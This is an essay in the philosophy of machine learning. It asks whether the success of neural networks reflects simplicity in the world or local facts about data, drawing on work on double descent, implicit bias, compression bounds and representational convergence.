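Nancy Cartwright and John Dupré take a similar view of unity. In *The Dappled World* (1999), Cartwright argues that the laws of physics hold where a stable arrangement of parts is shielded from interference, as in the solar system or a well-built battery. She calls such an arrangement a nomological machine. In an example she takes from the philosopher Otto Neurath, the wind carries a banknote across a square in Vienna, and no physicist can predict where it will land. Cartwright thinks we have no good reason to assume that Newton's laws still govern its whole path. On her view, the world may be a patchwork of laws, each of which applies in its own domain.

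Defenders of universal laws reply that a law can hold where nobody can do the calculation, and they can calculate part of what happens here. A breeze of 5 metres per second pushes on a one-gram banknote facing it with a force of about 0.15 newtons, some 15 times the note's weight. For a coin, the force is only about a tenth of its weight. The same mechanics therefore explains why the note sails away and the coin drops. Cartwright could answer that the formula for the wind's force is an engineer's rule with a measured coefficient, so its success does not show that more fundamental laws cover the case. The banknote example does not settle the dispute, but it gives unifiers a reason to keep trying, which is enough to support Kitcher's modest advice to find as much unity as the world permits.

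Dupré's *The Disorder of Things* (1993) argues that there are many equally real ways of classifying living things, and that these cut across each other. Botanists at the time placed onions and garlic in the lily family, but cooks have good reason to separate them from lilies. Ecologists group animals by what they eat, often regardless of ancestry.

A unifier can reply that some classifications support far more predictions than others. If we learn that an animal is a mammal, we can expect hair, milk, three small bones in each ear and much else. Dupré can accept this and still deny that classifying animals by ancestry is best for every purpose. If we want to know which animals in a lake will starve if the plankton dies, we learn more from what they eat than from how they are related.

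### Regularities in photographs

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward apply the local-facts reading to neural networks. They think networks classify images well because images have specific statistical features that networks can use.

Natural images are scale invariant, which means that their statistics stay the same when we zoom in or out. In the 1990s, Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and replaced blocks of pixels with their averages. The distribution of contrast kept the same shape for blocks of up to 32 by 32 pixels. Ruderman attributed this to the objects in the pictures. Two points on one tree trunk usually have similar brightness, while brightness often jumps at an edge, and objects appear in a wide range of sizes. He reproduced the scaling with a model in which cardboard shapes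 of different greys fall on top of each other at random.

A second feature is the similarity of nearby points within an object, which Batterman and Woodward call smoothness. They suggest that smoothness suits networks because the usual training method tends to find functions with small coefficients, and these functions mostly change gradually. A third feature is that few pictures are ambiguous. People rarely photograph anything halfway between a cat and a dog, so a classifier can place the boundary between them slightly wrong without making many mistakes.

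A network cannot identify pictures of cats from these features alone. Batterman and Woodward think it needs higher-order correlations, which are patterns among three or more pixels that do not show up in any pair. Suppose pictures have three pixels, each black or white. One class contains the four pictures with an even number of white pixels, and the other contains the four with an odd number. In both classes, each pixel is white in half the pictures, and each pair is white together in a quarter of them. But all three pixels are white in a quarter of the "odd" pictures and in none of the "even" ones. A learner can tell the classes apart only by considering all three pixels together.

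Batterman and Woodward report that, in a standard collection of handwritten digits, correlations among three pixels separate the digits clearly better than correlations between two. This does not show that networks use the three-pixel correlations. As evidence that they do, Batterman and Woodward cite work by Maria Refinetti and colleagues, who found signs that networks learn average brightness and pairwise correlations first and more complicated patterns later. The clearest demonstration by Refinetti's group uses a single artificial neuron that can draw only a straight boundary, and Batterman and Woodward call the results for larger networks somewhat preliminary.

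Some of the match between networks and images may also exist before training. In a doctoral thesis, Pirovano generated artificial images with different scaling exponents and found that networks were most sensitive near the exponent typical of natural images. Untrained convolutional networks showed the same pattern, so he attributes the pattern to their structure rather than to learning.

These regularities probably do not amount to simplicity. The scaling law is simple in the ordinary sense that one formula with two constants describes it, but it holds for cats and dogs alike. The patterns that distinguish the classes are probably complicated. A picture of a digit has 784 pixels, which form about 307,000 pairs and 80 million triples. Batterman and Woodward expect that the functions networks learn are also complicated and may not correspond to anything a person would recognize. They add that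 calling these functions simple would not explain why they work on new pictures. The functions work because they fit the features that images happen to have.

### Data that people have tidied

Some of these features may come from the people who make data sets. Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher who studies how biologists share their results, argues in *Data-Centric Biology* (2016) that data must be prepared before use. Curators choose formats and labels and decide what to leave out, so that other laboratories can use the measurements as evidence. Her account suggests that data are simple partly because people collect, select and standardize them.

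The image collection CIFAR-10 has separate classes for cars and trucks but leaves pickup trucks out of both, which removes many of the cases that would be hard to assign to one class or the other. In the handwritten digit collection, every digit is centred and scaled to a similar size. A network that learns from such data has an easier task than it would have with unprepared images, so its success is weaker evidence that the world is simple.

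But curation cannot explain everything. Ruderman noted that researchers found scaling in sets of natural photographs from quite different environments, and nobody had selected the photographs for ease of classification. Internet text is a bigger problem for the proposal, because language models learn from it very well even though billions of people wrote it for their own purposes, without a common format or set of labels.

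Developers filter this text heavily, which a defender of the proposal could cite. For GPT-3, introduced in 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes. But the remaining text still covered an enormous range of subjects and styles, and discarding spam does not make the rest simple. More plausibly, the writers standardized the text themselves by following shared rules of spelling and grammar so that others could understand them. That would be a local fact about language, and it would hold whether or not anyone collected the text.

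### Whether a good method has to match the facts

Sterkenburg holds that a method can be good without matching the facts. Structural risk minimization gives the designer of the fish counter a guarantee about errors whatever the facts about fish are, and according to the luckiness argument, a poor match with those facts does little harm.

Norton could reply that the guarantee also depends on a fact, because it requires the pictures to come independently from one fixed source. Sterkenburg himself notes that this assumption works as a kind of uniformity of nature. But the assumption concerns how the examples reach the learner, and implies nothing about whether the rule for recognizing seabass is simple. If the examples are independent, the same penalty is justified for fish, mangoes or insurance claims. This justification is more general than one would expect from Norton's theory, although he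 could describe independence as one local fact that many domains share.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. Batterman and Woodward deny that any single ranking of hypotheses predicts success in every domain, and Sterkenburg offers no such ranking. Sterkenburg and colleagues also accept that designers have to check a simple class against what they believe about the domain, because the guarantee is only relative to the best hypothesis in the class, and local facts determine how good that hypothesis is.

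### One architecture in many domains

If learners succeed with text, images and speech because of facts peculiar to each, it seems a remarkable coincidence that transformers suit all three.

Part of the answer may be the designers' own knowledge. Muhlstein (2020) argues in *The Relativity of Induction* that learning systems inherit biases from what researchers learned earlier, through the researchers' choices of structure, training procedure and settings. On this view, people added local knowledge to the transformer when they adapted it to images, for example by deciding how to cut a picture into pieces.

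A network can also learn local facts from data instead of having them built in. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared transformers with convolutional networks. The transformers did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million. The local-facts reading predicts this result if the transformers learned from the extra images the facts about neighbouring pixels that are built into convolutional networks.

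However, the no-free-lunch theorems imply that a network also needs a suitable bias to learn local facts. If the same bias works for text, images and speech, these domains must have something in common. Norton accepts that the background facts in different cases can be similar enough for a common idea of simplicity to seem to apply, but he expects the similarity to end as we consider more distant cases. The more domains one network design can handle, the less Norton's position differs from the claim that the world has a general structure that learners can use.

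Batterman and Woodward's best example of a limit is tabular data, such as customer records, which lack the smoothness and strong local correlations of images. They cite studies from 2022 in which networks did worse on tables than methods based on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. In 2025, however, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a transformer they had trained on millions of artificial tables, did better than tree-based methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. So the earlier networks may have done worse because they had too little training on tables, rather than because their architecture was unsuitable.

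A local-facts theorist can say that TabPFN succeeds because it learned what tables are like. But Hollmann and colleagues reported in their 2022 paper on the first version that the process generating their artificial training tables favoured simple causal structures, so a defender of the ontological reading can claim the success too. Someone could separate these explanations by training the same network on artificial tables generated without that preference and comparing the two versions' predictions on real tables.

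## Why large neural networks generalize, and whether simplicity explains it

According to the argument from learning theory, a designer should choose a hypothesis class of low capacity or accept a worse fit in exchange for simplicity. Designers of large neural networks often do neither. They use networks with far more adjustable weights than training examples, and train them until they make no mistakes on the training data. This perfect fit to the data, including its noise, is called interpolation. Many of these networks predict very well, although on the classical view they should predict badly. A popular explanation is that networks tend toward simple hypotheses even though no one designed them to. Researchers disagree about how much this tendency explains.

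### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the problem hard to ignore in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 with a random one of the ten classes, so the photographs carried no information about their labels. They trained standard networks on the true labels and on the random ones, with the same settings and no explicit regularization. The test error, which is the share of mistakes on 10,000 other photographs, estimates the true error.

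| Network | Weights | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |

The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly but learned nothing useful from them, since their test error was no better than the 90% that guessing gives. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network still got 95.2% of the random training labels right.

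This experiment shows that the classical explanation can't be saved by arguing that training reaches only a small, low-capacity part of what a network can represent. Uniform convergence requires a single margin between training error and true error that covers every source of data, including one with random labels. On random labels, the Inception network had a training error of zero and a true error of about 90%, so the margin for 50,000 examples cannot be much below 90 percentage points. For the true labels, the theory therefore guarantees little more than that the network will do no worse than guessing, although its test error was 14.3%.

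Zhang and colleagues also switched explicit regularization on and off. Adding randomly cropped copies of the photographs and a penalty on large weights cut the Inception network's test error from 14.3% to 11.0%. On ImageNet, regularization cut the error more, from 40.2% to 22.2%. But even the unregularized network did far better than guessing, which is wrong 99.9% of the time, and a network with two regularizers still fitted 91% of randomly assigned ImageNet labels. The presence of regularization therefore does not distinguish networks that generalize from networks that memorize.

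Noise makes the mismatch with the classical theory worse. Suppose a random tenth of the labels are wrong, so that even the best hypothesis has a true error of 10%. An interpolating hypothesis has a training error of zero, so its true error is at least 10 percentage points higher than its training error, however many examples there are. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, no guarantee that this gap shrinks towards zero can apply to such a hypothesis.

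None of this refutes the classical theory. Its fundamental theorem gives the condition for a guarantee that holds whatever the source of the data, and a method without that guarantee may still do well on photographs. Anyone who wants the guarantee still has to follow the classical advice, but that advice no longer explains why these networks succeed, because their designers did not follow it. The best argument for the methodological reading therefore covers less of machine learning than it once did.

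### Double descent

Textbooks describe a trade-off in which test error first falls as a hypothesis class grows more flexible, because the class contains better hypotheses, and then rises, because the method begins to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) kept enlarging the class after it could fit the training data perfectly, and found that test error fell a second time. They named this curve double descent.

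Their main example uses 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The network's first layer computes random features of each picture, and training adjusts only how the second layer combines them. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, the smallest number that allowed a perfect fit to the training pictures, and the network was useless for telling digits apart at that size. With more features, the error dropped below its minimum before the peak. In an ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 pictures, the peak came near 40,000 weights, or only about 50 hidden units, which is one weight for each combination of a picture and a digit class.

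Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to having more perfect fits to choose from. At the peak there is essentially one perfect fit, and it has to bend sharply to pass through every point. A larger class contains more perfect fits, some of them much smoother. They measure smoothness by a norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. When they fitted ten points on a graph, the norm (after rescaling) was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000. They call choosing the smoothest perfect fit "a form of Occam's razor", but they claim only that smoothness seems to suit the data sets they studied. That claim is closer to the local-facts reading than the mention of Occam suggests.

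Double descent is an old finding that also occurs outside neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, and Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, notes that it occurs in linear regression. In 2023 Curth and two colleagues argued that for several methods, which did not include deep networks, the second descent is an artefact of how parameters are counted, and that the old U-shaped curve returns if one counts effective parameters instead.

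The puzzle also does not arise for every large network. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a perfect fit to ImageNet might take a billion weights, more than many networks for that task had at the time. Wilson notes that large language models often have fewer parameters than training data points. The classical trade-off may still apply when a network is too small to fit its training data perfectly.

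### How training chooses among perfect fits

If many hypotheses fit the training data perfectly, the choice between them must depend on something other than fit. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) proposed that training implicitly keeps the norm of the weights small, and that this matters more for generalization than the size of the network.

A case with one equation and two unknowns shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a shopper pays 5 euros for one apple and two pears. A learner has to work out the price of an apple, a, and the price of a pear, p, and this receipt is its only training example. It fits perfectly if

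a + 2p = 5

This has infinitely many solutions, for example a = 5 and p = 0, or a = 3 and p = 1.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Here, each price changes in proportion to how many of that fruit the shopper bought, so p always changes by twice as much as a. Suppose both prices start at zero and each change is a tenth of the remaining error times the number of that fruit bought. The steps are then as follows.

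| Step | a | p | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 4.375 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The final pair has a norm of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, which is the smallest of any solution. Prices of 3 and 1 have a norm of 3.16, and prices of 5 and 0 have a norm of 5. On a graph of a against p, the solutions form a straight line. Gradient descent from the origin moves at a right angle to that line, so it arrives at the solution closest to the origin. Starting elsewhere can lead to a different solution. From a = 4 and p = 0, the same procedure ends at a = 4.2 and p = 0.4.

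Zhang and colleagues show that this holds for linear models in general. If a model has enough input variables to fit any labels perfectly, gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest norm. Networks with several layers are not linear in their weights, so the result does not directly apply to them, although a linear approximation works well under some training conditions.

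Sterkenburg and colleagues find the same three steps in most of the new explanations of why interpolating networks generalize. The first is that training favors some of the functions that fit the data perfectly over others. The second is to describe the favored function as simple, because its norm is small, its curve is smooth or its description is short. The third is to assume that simple hypotheses are good ones.

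In the fruit example, the first step is arithmetic, but the second depends on the choice of units. If the learner prices pears by the box of ten, the shopper bought one apple and 0.2 boxes, and the solution with the smallest norm becomes about 4.81 euros for an apple and 0.96 for a box, or roughly 10 cents a pear. The "simplest" price of an apple has risen from 1 euro to almost 5, although the receipt is the same. The third step is a claim about what the shop charges, which neither calculation supports. A shopper who knows that apples and pears usually cost about the same would use that local fact to estimate 1.67 euros for each.

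Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with real data. They computed the smallest-norm perfect fit to the MNIST digits, and its test error was 1.2%. When they first passed the images through a set of filters, the error halved to 0.6%, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. A smaller norm therefore did not mean better predictions across the two representations of the images, and they concluded that the norm explains only a small part of generalization.

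The new accounts explain how a perfect fit to noise can be harmless. Peter Bartlett and colleagues describe some interpolating hypotheses as the sum of a simple part, which makes the predictions, and a spiky part, which fits the noise. Suppose 1,000 training labels are wrong, and the hypothesis differs from a smooth rule only in a tiny region around each of them. If each region contains one in a million new inputs, the spikes affect only 0.1% of predictions. The predictions will still be bad if the smooth rule is wrong, so the explanation is incomplete without a reason to expect the smooth rule to be right.

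### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that networks have a simplicity bias. It studies functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. The paper measures a function's complexity using a method based on the compression work of Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv in the 1970s, which roughly counts how many new patterns appear as one reads along the string. A string of 128 zeros scores very low, and the results of 128 coin tosses score high.

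They then set the weights of a ten-layer network at random, without any training, and recorded which function it computed. Over 100 million repetitions, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is its complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complicated one. By contrast, a function picked at random from the whole list will almost always be complicated.

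The cancellation is sensitive to how fast the probability falls with K. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 100 would together be 2⁸ = 256 times as likely as functions of complexity 20. At 2^(−0.5K), they would be about a trillion times as likely.

Mingard and colleagues could test this because drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the simplicity bias in networks whose units apply an S-shaped function called tanh. When the weights had a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complicated functions so outnumbered them that random networks mostly computed complicated ones. The researchers trained both kinds of network to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64. The network with the stronger bias made far fewer mistakes when the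 target function was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complicated. A learner that picked at random among the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the training set did no better than chance on any target.

They also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be by combining the probabilities before training with how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The predictions matched the main pattern in the trained networks, which suggests that much of the bias comes from the architecture and initial weights rather than gradient descent. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, widening the range of the initial weights also made the networks' predictions worse.

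This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, because the researchers changed the strength of the bias and observed the effect. The main doubt is whether the result extends to much larger networks. Goldblum and colleagues found that even untrained versions of GPT-2 favour simple sequences, though the effect was very small on their cruder measure of complexity.

Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of networks in science tells us "something deep about the structure of the natural world", which is the ontological reading. Their experiment supports only the conditional claim that a simplicity bias helps if the target is simple. The researchers chose the targets themselves, so the results cannot show how often targets in nature are simple. For photographs and digits, they rely on other work that describes those data sets as relatively simple.

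### Wilson's case that nothing needs rethinking

Wilson argues that Zhang and colleagues, and many others since, have exaggerated the mystery. He recommends a "soft inductive bias", in which the designer keeps a very flexible hypothesis class and penalizes some hypotheses more than others without ruling any out. For polynomials, the penalty can be the sum of the squared coefficients, with each square multiplied by γ^j, where j is the corresponding power of x and γ is a number above 1. High powers are then penalized much more than low ones.

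With γ = 10, the line y = x through the three pressure readings has a penalty of 10, while the bumpy curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) has a penalty of 6,076. The cubic with the lowest penalty among those that fit the readings exactly differs slightly from the line. Its penalty is about 7.9, and it predicts a pressure of 3.89 at temperature 4, where the line predicts 4 and the bumpy curve predicts 10.

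In Wilson's simulations, a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty of this kind did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial, for three target functions of different complexity and for small and large samples. A degree-150 polynomial with such a penalty can also fit pure noise perfectly, as the networks did. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that is not a neural network, reproduced Zhang and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10 photographs with partly random labels.

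These examples favour the methodological reading, since the penalized polynomial did well even when the target was complicated. They also show that models other than deep networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. But Wilson put the preference for low powers into the polynomial by hand. He still has to show that networks have a comparable preference, and he argues that adding weights strengthens it. As a network grows, a larger share of its perfect fits are "flat", meaning that many of the weights can change slightly without changing the predictions much. Such weights can be stored less precisely, so a flat solution can take up less memory even though it has more weights. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted the data, and got predictions competitive with those of ordinary training. He says it is an open question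 why larger networks have a stronger preference, and acknowledges that one can construct flat solutions that generalize badly, because flatness depends on how one writes down the weights.

### The explanatory gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the last of the three steps. The classical theorem connects the low capacity of a hypothesis class to a small gap between training error and true error. The new accounts use notions of simplicity that apply to single hypotheses and, unlike capacity, depend on the encoding, as the price of pears by the box illustrates. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting any of these notions to good predictions, and they call the missing connection an explanatory gap. In their view, the name "Occam's razor" makes a substantive assumption look like a principle of method.

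Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the classical account has a gap too, since a simple class is useful only if it contains a good hypothesis. But they point out that the classical theorem explains, without any assumption about the domain, why a method's training error is close to its true error. In the new accounts, the whole explanation depends on the assumption that the preferred hypotheses are good.

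There is reason to think that no classical theorem could fill the gap. An interpolating method has zero training error, so the difference between its true and training errors equals its true error. Guaranteeing that this difference is small for every source would therefore guarantee good predictions for every source, which the no-free-lunch theorems rule out. Ohad Shamir argued in 2022 that an interpolating method that does well on one learning problem must fail on others. So an explanation of why interpolating networks succeed must include some fact about the data. This might be general simplicity, as Chen's principle would suggest, or the particular statistics of images that Batterman and Woodward describe. In either case, the methodological reading alone cannot explain why these networks succeed.

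### Compression bounds

Wilson thinks that a suitable theorem has existed for decades. The designer fixes a prior over hypotheses before seeing the data, giving more probability to those with short descriptions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every hypothesis then exceeds its training error by at most

√((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where P is the hypothesis's prior probability and n is the number of examples. This is the bound that Goldblum and colleagues used, with P in place of a description length. It applies to single hypotheses, and it takes no account of how many others the network could have represented.

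To use it, an engineer trains a network, compresses it, and measures the size of the file. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a file of about 1,440 bits (roughly two lines of text) would put the bound on true error 10 percentage points above the training error. A network with 1.65 million weights takes up about 53 million bits when stored in the usual way, so it has to be extremely compressible for the bound to be useful. PAC-Bayes bounds, a refinement of this approach, are less demanding. If many nearby networks would do equally well, the engineer need not specify exactly which one to use, which saves bits. Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used such a bound in 2022 to show, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had a true error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

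The bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones. A network that fits random labels can reproduce them from the photographs, so its description must nearly always be at least about as long as a list of the labels. For 50,000 labels with ten classes, that is about 166,000 bits, and the bound exceeds 100%. The VC dimension cannot distinguish true labels from random ones because it doesn't depend on the labels. Wilson concludes that compressed size is the formal measure of simplicity that Zhang and colleagues said was missing.

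Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, so the connection between simplicity and good predictions depends on an assumption about the learning problem. They note that Lotfi and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that real data sets are highly structured.

This is too strong as an objection to the guarantee. The engineer does not have to assume that the network is compressible, because the file size shows whether it is. Sterkenburg and colleagues also remark that Wilson's bound is essentially structural risk minimization, with weights that depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg's luckiness argument for that method should therefore also cover a prior that favours short files.

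The reply succeeds as an objection to the explanation. A small file is enough to prove that the network will predict well, but it does not explain why a network with such a short description could fit 50,000 photographs, which depends partly on the photographs themselves. The bound is also only an upper limit on error, so a network that compresses badly may predict just as well as one that compresses well. As with Occam algorithms, the proof would work equally well for a prior that favoured some set of long descriptions. The compression bounds therefore support the methodological reading, in which simplicity is a way to obtain guarantees, but facts about the data are still needed to explain why networks succeed.

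### Tasks where a simplicity bias does not help

If those facts amounted to general simplicity, a bias towards simple functions should help nearly everywhere. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for exceptions in more than 20 data sets. They built on earlier evidence that the bias in common networks comes largely from the activation function, the fixed rule that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

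Teney and colleagues used an algorithm to design the rule instead. They defined the rule by the heights of about 50 points joined by straight segments. An inner loop trained a network with a given rule, and an outer loop adjusted the rule to improve predictions on data the inner loop had not used. To measure how complicated a trained network's function was, they moved in a straight line from one training example to another and added up every rise and fall in the output. An output that rises once from 0 to 1 scores 1, and one that goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and up to 1 again scores 3.

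For classifying images, the redesigned rules hardly improved on ReLU. Starting from ReLU, the search arrived at something very similar to GeLU, a smooth variant that engineers already use. The researchers then changed only the form of the answer. The network had to output the number of the class, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing one of ten classes. The researchers rounded this output to the nearest class. All networks did worse at this, but those with redesigned rules did clearly better than those with ReLU and computed more complicated functions.

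This comparison is a problem for the ontological reading. The pictures and the correct answers were the same in both tasks, so the simplicity of the world cannot explain why ReLU was nearly ideal for one and not the other. The difference came from the form of the answer. A picture halfway between a 3 and an 8 does not look like a 5 or a 6, so a network that outputs the digit as a number has to jump from 3 to 8, whereas a smooth function would pass through the values in between.

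Results on tabular data were mixed. On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and redesigning the rules closed the gap. A small change in an input, such as moving to the next day of the week, can change the answer a lot, and a bias towards gradual functions makes such jumps hard to learn. But the best level of complexity varied from table to table, as the local-facts reading predicts, and for some tables a simple function was best.

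Teney and colleagues picked tasks where they expected the simplicity bias to do harm, so their results do not show how common such tasks are. The image experiments used a small three-layer network. Complexity may not fully explain the gains, because on one dataset of house numbers, the networks with redesigned rules and those with ReLU differed in accuracy even when their functions were equally complex.

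Marina Dubova and colleagues draw a similar lesson for science as a whole in *Is Ockham's Razor Losing Its Edge?* (2025), a review in PNAS. They discuss fields where very complex models have succeeded, such as protein folding and climate forecasting, and conclude that such models are sometimes essential for progress. On their account, scientists value simplicity as a proxy for other things, including accurate predictions, ease of interpretation, usefulness in guiding new research, and low cost. Simplicity can serve one of these aims while failing another. For example, with plenty of measurements, separate means for the two batches of wire predict better than a shared mean, but the shared mean is still easier to write on a label. Dubova and colleagues therefore treat simplicity partly as a method and partly as a convenience, and recommend using simple and complex models alongside each other.

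## Whether trained networks are simple and unified inside

The experiments of Mingard and colleagues suggest that networks tend to compute simple functions. But a network can compute a simple function in a complicated way. Suppose two networks both output twice a number's distance from zero, so that 3 and −3 both give 6. The first network takes the absolute value and multiplies it by 2. The second has one path that multiplies positive numbers by 2 and another that multiplies negative numbers by −2. No test of their outputs can distinguish them. Raising the first network's multiplier from 2 to 3 makes it output 9 for both 3 and −3, while the same change to the second network's positive path makes it output 9 for 3 but still 6 for −3.

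Researchers can't tell whether a network is simple or unified inside from the Kolmogorov complexity of the function it computes, because the shortest program for that function is the same however the network computes it. They have to examine the network's internals.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks with different designs and training data are converging on one shared representation of reality. A representation here is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network computes for each input. The individual numbers in two networks' vectors don't correspond, so the paper compares which inputs each network places close together.

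Their main test uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision network turns each picture into a vector, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each picture, the researchers list the ten pictures with the nearest vectors. They then list the ten captions nearest to that picture's caption and count how many of them belong to pictures on the first list. The score is the average count divided by ten.

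Better language models agreed more with vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with each other. But the highest score between language and vision was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. That is far above the score of about 0.01 (10/1,023) expected from two unrelated networks, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether it is strong agreement. Longer captions raised the scores, which suggests that part of the gap comes from what captions leave out.

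Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for the convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and networks are biased towards simple fits, more strongly as they grow. Huh and colleagues include the simplicity bias because two networks can agree on all the training data and still have different internals. However, the best evidence for that bias is about the functions networks compute. The two absolute-value networks compute the same simple function, so a bias towards simple functions would not favour one over the other. The explanation needs a bias towards simple mechanisms.

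They also give a mathematical argument that does not depend on simplicity. It applies to networks that learn by judging which observations occur close together in time. Under certain conditions, the best such network makes the similarity of two vectors (their inner product) equal, apart from a constant, to

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose lightning occurs in 1% of short periods, thunder in 2%, and both in 0.8%. They coincide 40 times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is ln 40, or about 3.7. If every event had exactly one picture and one sentence, the pictures would coincide as often as the sentences, and networks trained on either would arrive at the same similarities. Real pictures and captions don't match one to one, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys a belief in freedom of speech. The argument also holds however complicated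 the pattern of coincidences is, so networks could converge without being simple.

### Retests with better controls

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large networks can get high similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of coordinates in each vector. With 1,001 inputs, two unrelated coordinates of variance 1 have a squared covariance of about 0.001 by chance. Two networks with 1,000 coordinates each have a million such pairs, so their squared covariances add up to about 1,000 instead of zero. Depth also raises the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

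To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and find the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They then count just the part of the real score above this level, rescaled so that a perfect score is still 1. If the level is 0.4 and the real score is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

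They applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision networks. The table gives the correlation between each similarity measure and the language model's performance.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All pairwise similarities together | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after the best alignment | 0.89 | 0.39 |
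| Mutual nearest neighbours | The ten nearest inputs | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

So the convergence remains for neighbours but mostly disappears for overall geometry. Sharing neighbours is a much weaker kind of agreement. If four towns form two close pairs, each town has the same nearest neighbour whether the pairs are 10 or 1,000 kilometres apart. Gröger and colleagues also found no agreement on the distances between nearby inputs. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

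That description seems generous to the original hypothesis. Huh and colleagues argue mathematically that networks will agree on the similarities themselves, and the corrected scores show little sign of this. Still, the contrast between local and global agreement may need refining. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) examines which training conditions make each kind of agreement reliable across independent runs.

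Shuffling rules out luck as the source of the shared neighbours, but it doesn't show that they come from the structure of reality. They could also arise because people chose the photographs and wrote the captions, or because engineers build networks in similar ways. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest claim, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data, from the stronger claim that they recover reality itself. The retest supports at most part of the modest claim.

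### Networks that draw the same skull

Agreement between networks also doesn't show that each one is unified, since they could all be similar patchworks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary training does produce patchworks. The paper calls a representation fractured if the network has several separate mechanisms for something that one could do, as in the second absolute-value network, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. Its fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce both faults.

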